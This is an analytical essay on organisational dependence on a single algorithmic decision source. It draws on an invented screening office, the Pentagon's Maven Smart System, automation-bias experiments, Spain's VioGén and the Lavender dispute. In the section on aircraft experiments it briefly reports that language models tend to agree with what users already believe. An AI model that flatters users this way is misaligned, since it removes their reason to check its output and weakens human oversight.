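# How Organisations Come to Rely on a Single Algorithmic Source of Decisions

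## What reliance on a single decision source is

A *decision source* is a person, committee, written rule or algorithmic system that supplies the judgement an organisation acts on. An organisation relies on a single decision source when one source settles a recurring decision and the other ways of settling it have fallen out of use. The decision may be which tax return to audit, which traveller to question or which vehicle on a battlefield to treat as hostile.

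Reliance on a single decision source is older than computers. A firm can rely just as heavily on one veteran buyer or one rule book. People have also long hoped to hand such judgements to a method. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, recalls that in the 1960s many people expected operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things efficiently, to replace human decision-makers and their limitations. Later systems applied rules that their builders had drawn from experts. Current ones mostly learn from data, and their users often cannot follow how they reach a result, so they have to take it on trust. Many officials now use such systems. Customs agents get alerts about high-risk passengers, judges get software advice on parole, and tax inspectors start from a list of automatically generated red flags.

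### Finding the source of a decision

The source of a decision is whatever in fact supplies its justification, which is not always the person who signed it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memorandum from the director of the US government's personnel office to all federal agencies, applies this test to AI. Federal policy attaches extra duties to an AI system whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with serious effects, such as whether someone gets a job. Kupor tells agencies to treat whether an output is a principal basis as a "functional, not formal" question. An official who goes through the application, weighs it against the requirements and could defend the result from the file alone is the source, even if software summarised the file first. But if officials in practice approve the output without going back to the file, the output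 is the principal basis, despite the human approval step.

Kupor's test depends on the documented record, but an official who has already seen the system's reasons can write a rationale that looks independent. The test is therefore better at defining the source than at detecting it. Meyer argues that a person who receives an algorithm's output can contribute to the decision only if they also have other information. He gives the example of a bank employee who rules on a loan with only the system's output, and asks whether a human makes that decision at all. Under Kupor's test, the employee does not make the decision.

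Systems also differ in how much of the decision they take over. *Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a doctoral thesis on how security professionals respond to computer output, places them on a continuum. At one end, a system only informs, like a database that gives a police officer someone's criminal history. Further along, it advises, for example by producing a risk score and recommending that a border guard question a traveller or refuse entry. At the far end, it makes the initial decision, as happens with most traffic fines, and an official gets involved only if somebody objects.

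A system that ranks or filters cases acts partly as an adviser and partly as a decision-maker. A person still decides every case it puts forward, but nobody rules on the cases it leaves off the list, so the system decides those itself.

A human is *in the loop* when an output needs that person's approval before it takes effect. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself and the person only watches it but can intervene. Meyer's examples of automatic decisions that a person may supervise this second way include algorithmic trading and the control of complex networks.

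### An invented screening office

A hypothetical office screens reports of possible threats. It receives 1,000 a day, of which 10 are genuine. Twenty analysts read 50 each, so every report is read. If we generously assume that analysts recognise every genuine report they read, the office finds all 10.

The office then installs a system that flags 50 reports a day. Nine of those are genuine, and the other 41 are *false alarms*, meaning flagged reports that are not genuine. The system also fails to flag one genuine report, which is a *miss*. Four analysts now check 12 or 13 flagged reports each, so they can spend about four times as long on each one as before. The office cuts the other sixteen posts.

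Only 18% of this system's flags are right, even though it catches nine of the ten genuine reports and correctly passes over 949 of the 990 harmless ones, about 96%. Harmless reports outnumber genuine ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are genuine threats.

Real screening can give similar results. In a letter to the European Commission, the EDPB (2021), the EU's joint board of data-protection authorities, cited figures for the EU's screening of air-passenger records in 2019. Automated processing flagged 0.59% of passengers for further checks, and data on 0.11% went to the competent authorities. A little under one flag in five therefore reached the authorities, close to the 9 in 50 in the invented example, although those passengers were not necessarily genuine threats. The board applied these rates to an estimated 924 million passengers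 a year and calculated that about 5.5 million would be flagged, of whom 4.4 million would drop out after manual checks. Neither percentage counts the people the screening missed.

In the invented office, the four analysts are in the loop for the 50 flagged reports, but nobody is in or on the loop for the other 950.

### Dependence, heavy use and trust

An organisation is *dependent* on a source when it can no longer make a decision adequately without that source. Suppose the screening system stops working one morning, and four analysts can read only 200 of the day's 1,000 reports. If they take reports as they come, they will find 2 of the 10 genuine ones on an average day, and none on about one day in ten.

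| State of the office | Analysts | Reports a person reads | Genuine reports found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system | 20 | 1,000 | 10 |
| With the system | 4 | 50 | 9 |
| System off, staff unchanged | 4 | 200 | about 2 |

Installing the system cost the office one genuine report a day. Switching it off costs seven.

Heavy use alone would not have had this effect. The office could have kept all twenty analysts, giving sixteen of them other duties and a regular day of reading raw reports to stay in practice. Every report would still have passed through the system every day, but if the system was off, twenty people could have gone back to reading 50 reports each. This is a *fallback*, a working way of making the same decision without the system. It needs enough people who can still tell a genuine report from a harmless one, and reports that reach them in a form they can read.

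Somebody has to set the standard for "adequately", because that standard determines how much an office depends on its system. An office depends on its system completely if it must find 9 threats in 10, but not at all if finding 2 is enough.

An organisation can also have a plan for switching a system off and still lack a fallback. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) that Kupor's guidance interprets, requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing a high-impact system if it performs below the appropriate level, and for keeping it off until they have fixed the problem. The screening office could meet this requirement and leave 800 reports unread when it switched the system off.

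*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on how people use AI advice, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. A person can think little of a system and still have to rely on it. An analyst who threw out 41 false alarms yesterday may well distrust the system, but its flags are still the only list to work from.

The review also defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions are useful for measuring how one person responds to one piece of advice, but they do not measure how much an organisation depends on the source. Suppose the four analysts discard all 41 false alarms and keep all 9 genuine reports. They then show neither over-reliance nor under-reliance on any flag they check, but the office is exactly as dependent as before. Applying the experiments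 to working offices also requires care, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis selected used novices.

### What can be single

An organisation can own two systems and still have a single source of decisions. Whether it does depends largely on whether those systems are platforms or models. A *platform* gathers the data and runs the workflow, and a *model* is a replaceable component inside it that produces detections, scores or text.

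- Data. Two different models that learn from the same records will tend to inherit the same gaps. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested this across separate decision-makers and found that shared training data reliably made the same people receive the bad outcomes.
- Model. Two products with different screens may run on one model underneath. Here Bommasani's results were mixed: where decision-makers adapted the same large general-purpose model, the likeness of their outcomes depended a good deal on how they adapted it.
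- Platform. An office may run several models and compare them, but if all of them live inside one platform, they go down together.
- Supplier. Even separate platforms can disappear at once if one company provides both and goes bankrupt or ends the contract.

Decision sources that share data or a model make similar errors. Sources that share a platform or supplier all go down when it fails, even if their errors are quite different. Adding a second model from the same supplier therefore doesn't protect an office against that supplier's outages.

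Nor does the number of components settle the count. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider packaging many algorithms into one "ensemble", and they still count the result as a single algorithm. They also argue that such an ensemble can do at least as well as its parts would do separately, though they doubt that building one is always practical. So a single source need not be a bad source. (Their subject is many organisations sharing one algorithm, which is a separate problem: a firm can depend on a system that nobody else uses.)

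By the same reasoning, a platform that draws on many sensors, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, is a single source if the person who decides cannot see conflicts between its inputs. Suppose the screening system combines border records, telephone tips and bank notices into one score. If a border record points one way and a tip the other, the analysts see only the score, not the disagreement. They would have several sources if they could open each feed separately and did so in practice.

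### The order in which dependence forms

First, the office routes its reports and feeds into one system, and the analysts stop receiving them by any other path. Staff then begin to rely on the system's output instead of searching for themselves. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Eventually, they lose the skill of picking one genuine report out of a hundred, because people who only check flags get no practice at it. Meyer notes the same danger for medical staff who act mainly on a diagnostic aid's indications.

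Errors become hard to see at about this point, because nobody reads the 950 unflagged reports and the daily miss goes unrecorded. Finally, the reliance persists because the analysts who remember reading everything retire, the money for the sixteen posts goes elsewhere, and the remaining analysts can neither show that the system is wrong nor work without it.

Organisations may not pass through these stages so neatly. The screening office became dependent on the day it gave up sixteen posts, before anyone had deferred to the algorithm or forgotten how to read a report. It could then have reversed the change by rehiring the same people. Some years later it would have to train new analysts first, and few people would be left who could teach them.

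## How several sources are merged into one system

Large organisations tend to become dependent more slowly than the invented screening office did, by adding one data feed after another to a system their staff already like. The US military's Maven Smart System, supplied by the US company Palantir, is a well-documented example. Commanders and analysts use it to find targets, choose weapons and follow the results of strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to use software to spot objects in surveillance footage.

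### What goes in and what comes out

In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in its version of Maven, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, cites industry sources who say the number is now much higher. Maven takes in drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals, text documents, and the positions of friendly forces and civilians.

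Going by the CSIS account and the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a strike passes through the system in roughly this order:

1. Computer-vision models search the video and images and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A person checks the label.
2. The user clicks on the detection, which moves it into a workflow for managing targets.
3. A recommendation algorithm proposes weapons or aircraft that could make the strike and ranks them. The user compares them on time to strike, distance and fuel.
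4. The user orders the strike from the same screen.
5. The user watches the result through the surveillance feeds.

Maven sends out orders as well as information, such as situation reports and intelligence that officials have cleared for allies. Large language models inside it answer analysts' questions and suggest courses of action.

Maven is a platform whose models can be replaced. Its vision models come from other parts of Project Maven, and outside companies supply its language models. In 2026 the Pentagon began removing one of the language models, Anthropic's Claude, from its classified systems while giving tens of thousands more people access to Maven.

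According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), users can switch different types of data on and off, so an analyst could notice that the radar and the drone video disagree. A commander who looks only at the ranked strike options probably couldn't see that disagreement, and so relies on a single source.

### What the merger is meant to fix

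Under the old arrangement, there was more imagery than analysts could review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite firm Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. A system that searches unwatched footage can therefore increase the number of sources an army uses to make decisions.

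Analysts also lost time collecting data from unconnected systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in a March 2026 interview that analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and “like 3 percent” analysing it. Cukor was estimating, and he is hardly neutral about a system he helped to create. But even if collection took only half of an analyst's shift, a system that did most of it would free up hours.

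Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. Because everyone works from one live map, two headquarters are also less likely to plan around different positions for the same troops.

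Merging systems so that detections transfer automatically eliminates copying errors, but it also removes a useful accidental check. Somebody who copies a detection from one system into another works slowly and makes mistakes, but has a chance to notice that the two systems disagree.

### How good the evidence is

Stanley is also the source of the claim that Maven replaced eight or nine systems. He made it in a public demonstration in March 2026, where he described people “literally moving detections left and right”. By September he was putting the number at “six, eight, ten”, as Defense One reported. These are an official's rough counts, and his quoted remarks do not name the systems. (A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the March demonstration was an “extended Palantir commercial”.)

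"Replaced" is ambiguous too. Staff may have stopped opening an older system's screen while the system keeps running and sends its data to Maven. In that case the military has merged only the displays, and the older system could still serve as a fallback as long as someone can operate it.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which it practises finding targets and firing on them. Probasco (2024) claims in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the older one had more than 2,000.

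Probasco works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, watched an exercise in June 2023 and received Maven data from the corps. But she does not define “performance” or cite a source for the comparison. On its summary page, CSET calls the result “artillery firing efficiency”, which is narrower. Readers therefore can't tell whether the twenty people matched the older cell on targets per hour or on accuracy.

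The comparison also calls for caution because the study was a collaboration with the corps whose success it describes. The corps was firing at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was working in a war. It is also unclear who counts among the twenty, since Probasco's team saw several company engineers working alongside the troops. The comparison is decent evidence that far fewer people can move targets through the process, but weak evidence for a ratio of 100 to 1. CSIS still repeats the comparison as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity.

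Army leaders want to go further and make a thousand targeting decisions an hour. A cell of twenty, with one person on each decision, would have 72 seconds per decision.

In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before. Stanley later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures measure how fast the military could process targets, but not how many were correctly identified.

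### From one tool among several to the required one

Companies originally competed to supply Maven's components. Probasco found that at least 21 companies worked on the system, and that managers sometimes gave several of them the same task within a 90-day development cycle. At various times the programme had two interface developers, two cloud providers and several suppliers of vision models. Soldiers switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy had dropped. Palantir started as a subcontractor and rose to joint lead contractor as it became the main supplier of the interface and workflow. So the military could still compare models, but it increasingly did so inside one company's platform.

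The exercises gave other commands a reason to want Maven. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million to bring the system to thousands of users at five commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, and Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months. Starting from 20,000, that would give about 50,000 in January and 126,000 in September, so the claim is roughly right, though a little high for the months after January.

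Training came next. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, describes an eight-hour course for soldiers who will operate Maven, and plans to teach it to mid-career officers at the army's staff college. One college official wanted graduates to have "system parity" with the units they join. It is sensible to teach officers the tools they will use, but this also makes it harder to choose another system, since a unit that preferred one would have to retrain people who arrive knowing Maven.

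Up to this point, a unit could in principle avoid using Maven. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) ended that choice for one routine task. From 7 July 2026, it required Marine units to file their situation reports, the regular accounts of what a unit is doing, through an application inside Maven. To comply, commanders “must activate their MSS licenses”. The Marine Corps made the change because each level of command had been writing and combining its reports by hand, which wasted time and left information in silos (U.S. Marine Corps, 2026). The change also gives anyone who needs to read the reports a reason to use Maven.

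*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some 5,500 Marines used Maven in a month around the time the order took effect. The Marine Corps' licence had covered only certain commands and a single secret network. On 1 October the service widened it to every command, including the reserves, on any network where Maven is available.

The manually compiled situation report is the clearest example of an older method that Maven has replaced. There is less evidence that it has replaced older battlefield software. Stenson writes that Maven is designed to automate tasks that soldiers used to do on systems such as the army's Command Post Computing Environment, but this does not mean that the army has shut those systems down. In spring 2026, a spokesperson for US Transportation Command told DefenseScoop that Maven was one of several tools it used. Still, DefenseScoop's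 *Maven Smart System*, a page that collects its coverage, reports that Pentagon budget documents for 2027 include the aim of bringing command software “onto a single pane of glass”.

Permanent funding is the most formal step. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a *program of record*, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of September. Feinberg argued that this would provide “stable funding and resourcing”, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). He also expected it to bring rigorous testing and clear accountability, which an informal programme can lack. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

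The Pentagon may not have finished this step. In August an official still said that the department “is continuing to evaluate programmatic options”, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). Eight days before the deadline, Harper reported that Feinberg had ordered the change, but not that it was complete. Terrill, writing three weeks after the deadline, does not mention the new status.

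Accounts also differ on what the Pentagon has bought. Terrill describes Maven as government-owned software that Palantir developed. Stanley, in his March demonstration, called it “Palantir's software-as-a-service product”, and he has said he would rather pay for a licence than own software. The difference would matter if the military wanted to keep Maven running without Palantir.

### How a better rival can lose

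A technology has *increasing returns* when each person who adopts it makes it more valuable to the next. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic-history site EH.net, gives the example of railways, which benefit more from a track gauge that connecting lines already use. Maven could work in a similar way. Every unit that joins adds its reports to the shared picture, and more users give the developers more feedback. Allies that adopt Maven add to the effect. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported that NATO's own version became fully operational on 22 June 2026. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* reports that Poland has since agreed to pay about $300 million over five years to give Maven to all its armed forces.

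The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out what such returns do to a choice between two technologies. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives each technology a value to the newcomer that has two parts: what it is worth by itself, and a bonus for each existing user. Call the first part q, the number of users n and the bonus per user r. A newcomer then prefers A to B when

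qA + r·nA > qB + r·nB

which is the same as

nA − nB > (qB − qA) / r

The left side is A's lead in users, and the right side is B's advantage in quality, expressed as an equivalent number of users. Once A's lead exceeds that number, every newcomer chooses A, even if B is better.

Suppose that platform A by itself saves an officer 20 minutes a day, and that a new rival, B, which has no users yet, saves 50. Every 1,000 users on a platform add half a minute to the daily saving, because more of the people and data the officer needs are there. A therefore needs 60,000 users to match B's 30-minute advantage. These values are invented, but the top and bottom rows of the table use Maven's approximate user numbers for January and September 2026.

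| Users of A | Minutes A saves | Minutes B saves | A newcomer picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45 | 50 | B |
| 60,000 | 50 | 50 | either |
| 100,000 | 70 | 50 | A |

Neither product changes between the first row and the last, but by the last row a newcomer would no longer choose B. Improving B by 10 minutes would not change that, because it would still save the newcomer 10 minutes less than A. If all 100,000 users moved to B together, each would save 100 minutes a day instead of 70. But nobody moves alone, because the first to leave would save only 50.

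A worse product can get such a lead by arriving first or by luck. Arthur's full model has two kinds of adopter, one that naturally prefers A and one that naturally prefers B, and they arrive in random order. At first they all pick their favourite. But if enough people who prefer A happen to come early, A's lead passes the threshold, and from then on everyone chooses A, including those who prefer B.

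Arthur (1989) notes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that expectations can make this worse. Feinberg's memo is a plausible example, because it gives a command choosing software grounds to expect that Maven will still be around, with funding and colleagues who use it, and that a rival may not be.

It is unclear how well the model fits Maven, because nobody seems to have measured r, and it can't be worked out from the growth figures alone. Users would also have switched to Maven in large numbers if it was simply much better than the old tools, even if having more users didn't make it more attractive. Probasco leans towards this explanation, telling DefenseScoop that in her opinion Maven is growing “because people like it”.

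Returns can also diminish. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. The Pentagon's scarce input may be secure computing power, which Mazol called one of its biggest challenges, since it cannot train models on secret data in commercial data centres. If 100,000 users have to compete for limited computing power, each new user might make Maven slightly worse for the others.

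The biggest difference is that armies give orders, whereas Arthur assumes that adopters choose freely. The Marine Corps can add users to Maven without asking whether they prefer it. Arthur also assumes that nobody owns or prices the technologies, but Palantir has a strong reason to defend its position. Orders could also move users off an established system. In the invented example, a general could order all 100,000 users onto B and get the better outcome that no user could reach alone. The military would still bear the *switching cost*, which is everything it must spend or give up to replace a system, including the capacity it loses during the change.

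### Whether the Pentagon is locked in

In *Organizational Path Dependence*, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) adapt Arthur's idea to organisations, where orders, habits and internal politics matter as well as individual choices. They divide the process into three phases.

In the *preformation phase* the organisation still has many options, though its existing rules and culture shape which ones it considers. For Maven, this phase ran from roughly 2017 to 2020. The project began with intelligence analysis, and its leaders then turned it towards artillery. The system first came into use in late 2020, at the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, according to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System*.

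The phase ends at a *critical juncture*, when a choice sets off a self-reinforcing process. Arthur treats such triggers as small chance events. Sydow and colleagues argue that in organisations the triggers are often large and deliberate, citing the video-cassette war, in which Matsushita secured films for its VHS format through an agreement with Hollywood studios. Maven also began deliberately. A deputy defence secretary set up and funded the original team, and General Erik Kurilla backed the work at the 18th Airborne Corps before he took over Central Command.

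In the *formation phase*, the options narrow and it gets harder to go back, but the outcome is still open. The growth in users, the training courses and the bigger contracts all belong to this phase. Usefulness is only one cause of these changes. Managers may see mainly the evidence that favours the system they chose, and an office that controls the system may gain influence as it spreads.

In the *lock-in phase*, one way of working has become fixed. Newcomers have to adopt it, and the organisation keeps to it even when something better is available. The Marine reporting order is not locked in, because the Marine Corps could still cancel it, though it is a little like lock-in in that new units can't opt out. Long use alone would not amount to lock-in either, since Sydow and colleagues insist that path dependence has to mean more than persistence.

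Showing that the Pentagon is locked in would require an example of a better platform that it wanted but could not adopt. TechRadar lists Helsing's Clarity and Thales's HexaForce among the European alternatives to Maven, although Poland chose Maven after three years of tests and discussions. On the public evidence, Maven is therefore well into the formation phase, but lock-in is unproven.

Pentagon officials recognise the danger in one part of the system, the AI models. After the dispute with Anthropic, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had been “single-threaded on one vendor” for AI. He promised, in remarks that CSIS quotes, that it would never again rely on a single model, but his promise did not cover the platform.

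## How staff come to follow the system's output

An order can make staff open a system, as the Marine Corps' reporting order did with Maven, but it can't make them believe what they read there. Their reasons for following its output are partly psychological and partly organisational. People tend to trust a machine's answer and stop looking for reasons to doubt it, and the workplace often makes agreeing quicker and safer than disagreeing. Training may correct the habit of trusting the machine, but it won't give a hurried analyst more time to check the answer.

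### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias leads people to make *errors of commission*, when they act on wrong output, and *errors of omission*, when they fail to act because the system raised no alert. In the invented screening office, an analyst who passes on a false alarm without reading the report makes an error of commission. The daily miss looks like an error of omission, but even a sceptical analyst couldn't prevent it without seeing the unflagged reports.

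A related problem is *complacency*, in which people monitor a system less closely when it usually works. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a system can therefore weaken the human check on it. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and its users catch 5 of them. If the supplier cuts the errors to 6 but the users relax and catch only 1, 5 errors still get through.

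### Two experiments with aircraft

Survey experiments can isolate the psychological cause, because participants have no supervisor to persuade and nobody to blame them. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

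Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right.

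These figures measure influence, so a switch to the correct answer counts the same as a switch to the wrong one. Human advisers had influence too. When the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, a human analyst led people to change more answers than an AI did.

In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias by counting how often people switched from their own answer to a wrong one in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets did so in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

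Those percentages are low partly because they include many trials in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The gap in automation bias remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, and West Point's training is a plausible explanation. It is unproven, though, because the two surveys took place three years apart and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

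Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that some of these people may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the AI. Still, this experiment on its own gives more reason to worry about soldiers ignoring good advice than obeying bad advice.

An organisation may be able to shift that balance through how it describes the system. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true. An army that formally approves a system and teaches every officer to use it is in effect telling them that the system is well tested, whether or not it is.

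Ten rounds are too few to show how people behave after months with a system that is nearly always right. The experiments also used imaginary advisers that gave only a verdict. Current language models give their verdicts in fluent, confident prose, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes their errors harder to notice. The models also tend to agree with what the user already believes, which removes a reason to check.

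Ibrahim's team used three language models to label 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. Reported incidents of over-reliance increased as organisations deployed more AI. This is weak evidence that people have become less careful, because wider use would produce more incidents even if nobody's habits changed. The database also leaves out most cases where somebody checked the output and caught the mistake, so it can't show how often people over-rely on AI.

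### The cost of disagreeing

The screening office might introduce a new form that lets analysts agree with a flag by pressing one button but requires them to write a reason for rejecting it. The office might also mostly blame the system when an analyst forwards a false alarm, but blame the analyst for rejecting a genuine report.

Call the analyst's estimate of the chance that the flag is wrong p. Let a be the personal cost of agreeing with a wrong flag, o the personal cost of overriding a right one, and w the extra work of any override. An analyst who wants to keep these costs down will override when

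p·a > w + (1 − p)·o

which is the same as

p > (w + o) / (a + o)

The right side is how sure the analyst must be for an override to be worthwhile. The table shows this threshold for some invented costs.

| Cost of agreeing wrongly (a) | Cost of overriding wrongly (o) | Extra work (w) | Override only if more certain than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 83% |
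| 2 | 10 | 2 | 100% |

When blame is equal and no written reason is required, the analyst chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. Unequal blame discourages overrides more than requiring a written reason does, and the two together stop overrides altogether. In the bottom row, even an analyst who is certain that the flag is wrong gains nothing by overriding it.

An analyst who knows only that 41 of every 50 flags are false alarms is 82% sure that the next one is false, just short of the 83% needed for an override in the third row. The analyst therefore passes on every flag unless the report itself contains more evidence against it. A short time limit makes the analyst less likely to find that evidence. So does automation bias, since an analyst who assumes the system is right doesn't look for it. The two causes combine because the organisation raises the certainty needed for an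 override, while haste and automation bias keep the analyst from reaching it.

An analyst can justifiably face worse consequences for wrongly rejecting a flag than for wrongly accepting one. Missing an attack is worse than wasting an hour on a false alarm, so the office may reasonably want analysts to be very sure before they reject a flag. The difference becomes a problem when the consequences for the analyst no longer match the harm that each mistake does.

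Kahn and colleagues cite findings that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. Leaving a score alone looks like inaction, so it probably attracts less blame than changing it. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions. Accountability can therefore help, but probably only if staff have to answer for accepting scores as well as for changing them.

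The two causes acted together in two accidents in 2003, which killed three people. Failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of the US Patriot air-defence missile contributed to both. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures in which an automated aid made an error and the established practice was to default to the automated settings. Crews who followed that practice could go along with the error without any personal bias towards machines.

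### How Spanish police use VioGén

Since 2007, Spanish police have used the VioGén system to rate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer asks the woman set questions, such as whether her attacker used a weapon or showed controlling behaviour, and enters the answers. The software's rating helps determine what protection she gets. A woman with a high rating may get regular patrols past her home and a place in a shelter, and the police may monitor her abuser's movements.

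Spain trains its officers to overrule the rating when the evidence warrants it. But they accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by the Spanish foundation Eticas, gives the same figure. The German site reframe[Tech] attributes the figure to a 2014 study, so the later reports may be repeating an old measurement.

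Officers kept 95% of the algorithm's ratings, but this doesn't establish that Spain has left the decision to the algorithm, as Eticas concludes. If the ratings are usually sensible, a careful officer will usually agree with them. Officers also changed many ratings, some 356,000 if the 5% rate held for all of the roughly 7.1 million assessments since 2007. Identifying automation bias would require knowing how often officers kept ratings that were wrong.

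Staff may often be right to agree with the system. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* quotes Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such tools, as calling VioGén “among the best things available”. The *Times* investigation also credits the system with an overall reduction in repeat attacks.

The same investigation found that dozens of women whom VioGén had rated at low or no risk were later murdered. One of them was Lobna Hemid, who went to the police in Madrid in 2022. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the software rated her at low risk, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Her case does not show whether an officer working without VioGén would have seen the danger.

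Deaths among women with low ratings are also hard to interpret because so many women have low ratings. In November 2024, VioGén put about 85% of more than 100,000 active cases in its lowest categories. In March 2026, Madrid's regional government asked for a review of the system because three of the last four women killed in the region had low ratings (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). If the ratings carried no information, we would expect three or four of the four women to have had low ratings. But four deaths are far too few to distinguish a useless rating from a fairly good one.

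Spain has since replaced the system with VioGén 2, under a protocol that took effect on 30 June 2025. According to the trade union CCOO, the software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, which leaves four levels from low to extreme. Police have to enter more information about each victim and reassess her sooner after a new complaint. The protocol, set out in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), also provides for alerts to judges and prosecutors about cases that could become more violent or lethal, and a procedure for supervising certain cases.

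Removing the lowest risk level makes deference less dangerous, because an officer who accepts every rating will now treat each woman as being at some risk. The alerts also bring in judges and prosecutors, who may see something the officer missed. But neither change makes deference less common, since neither gives officers more time or protects those who raise a rating and turn out to be wrong.

VioGén also shows that staff can follow a system closely without thinking of it as an advanced machine. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) argues that VioGén does not count as AI under the EU's AI Act because it does not adapt after deployment.

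### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024, journalists reported that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to generate targets among suspected fighters in Gaza, and that officers had only seconds to check each one. The army denied the account. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that officers had only seconds was probably wrong. They write, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, that the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence commanders would accept.

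The two accounts differ on where the decision was made. If officers approved targets within seconds, the human check was close to a formality. If commanders set the required confidence in advance, they made the crucial judgement then, by deciding how many mistakes to tolerate. Suppose a commander accepts every person whom a system rates as at least 80% likely to be a fighter. If those ratings are accurate, up to 20 in every 100 will not be fighters, and the officer checking the list needs time and other evidence to remove them.

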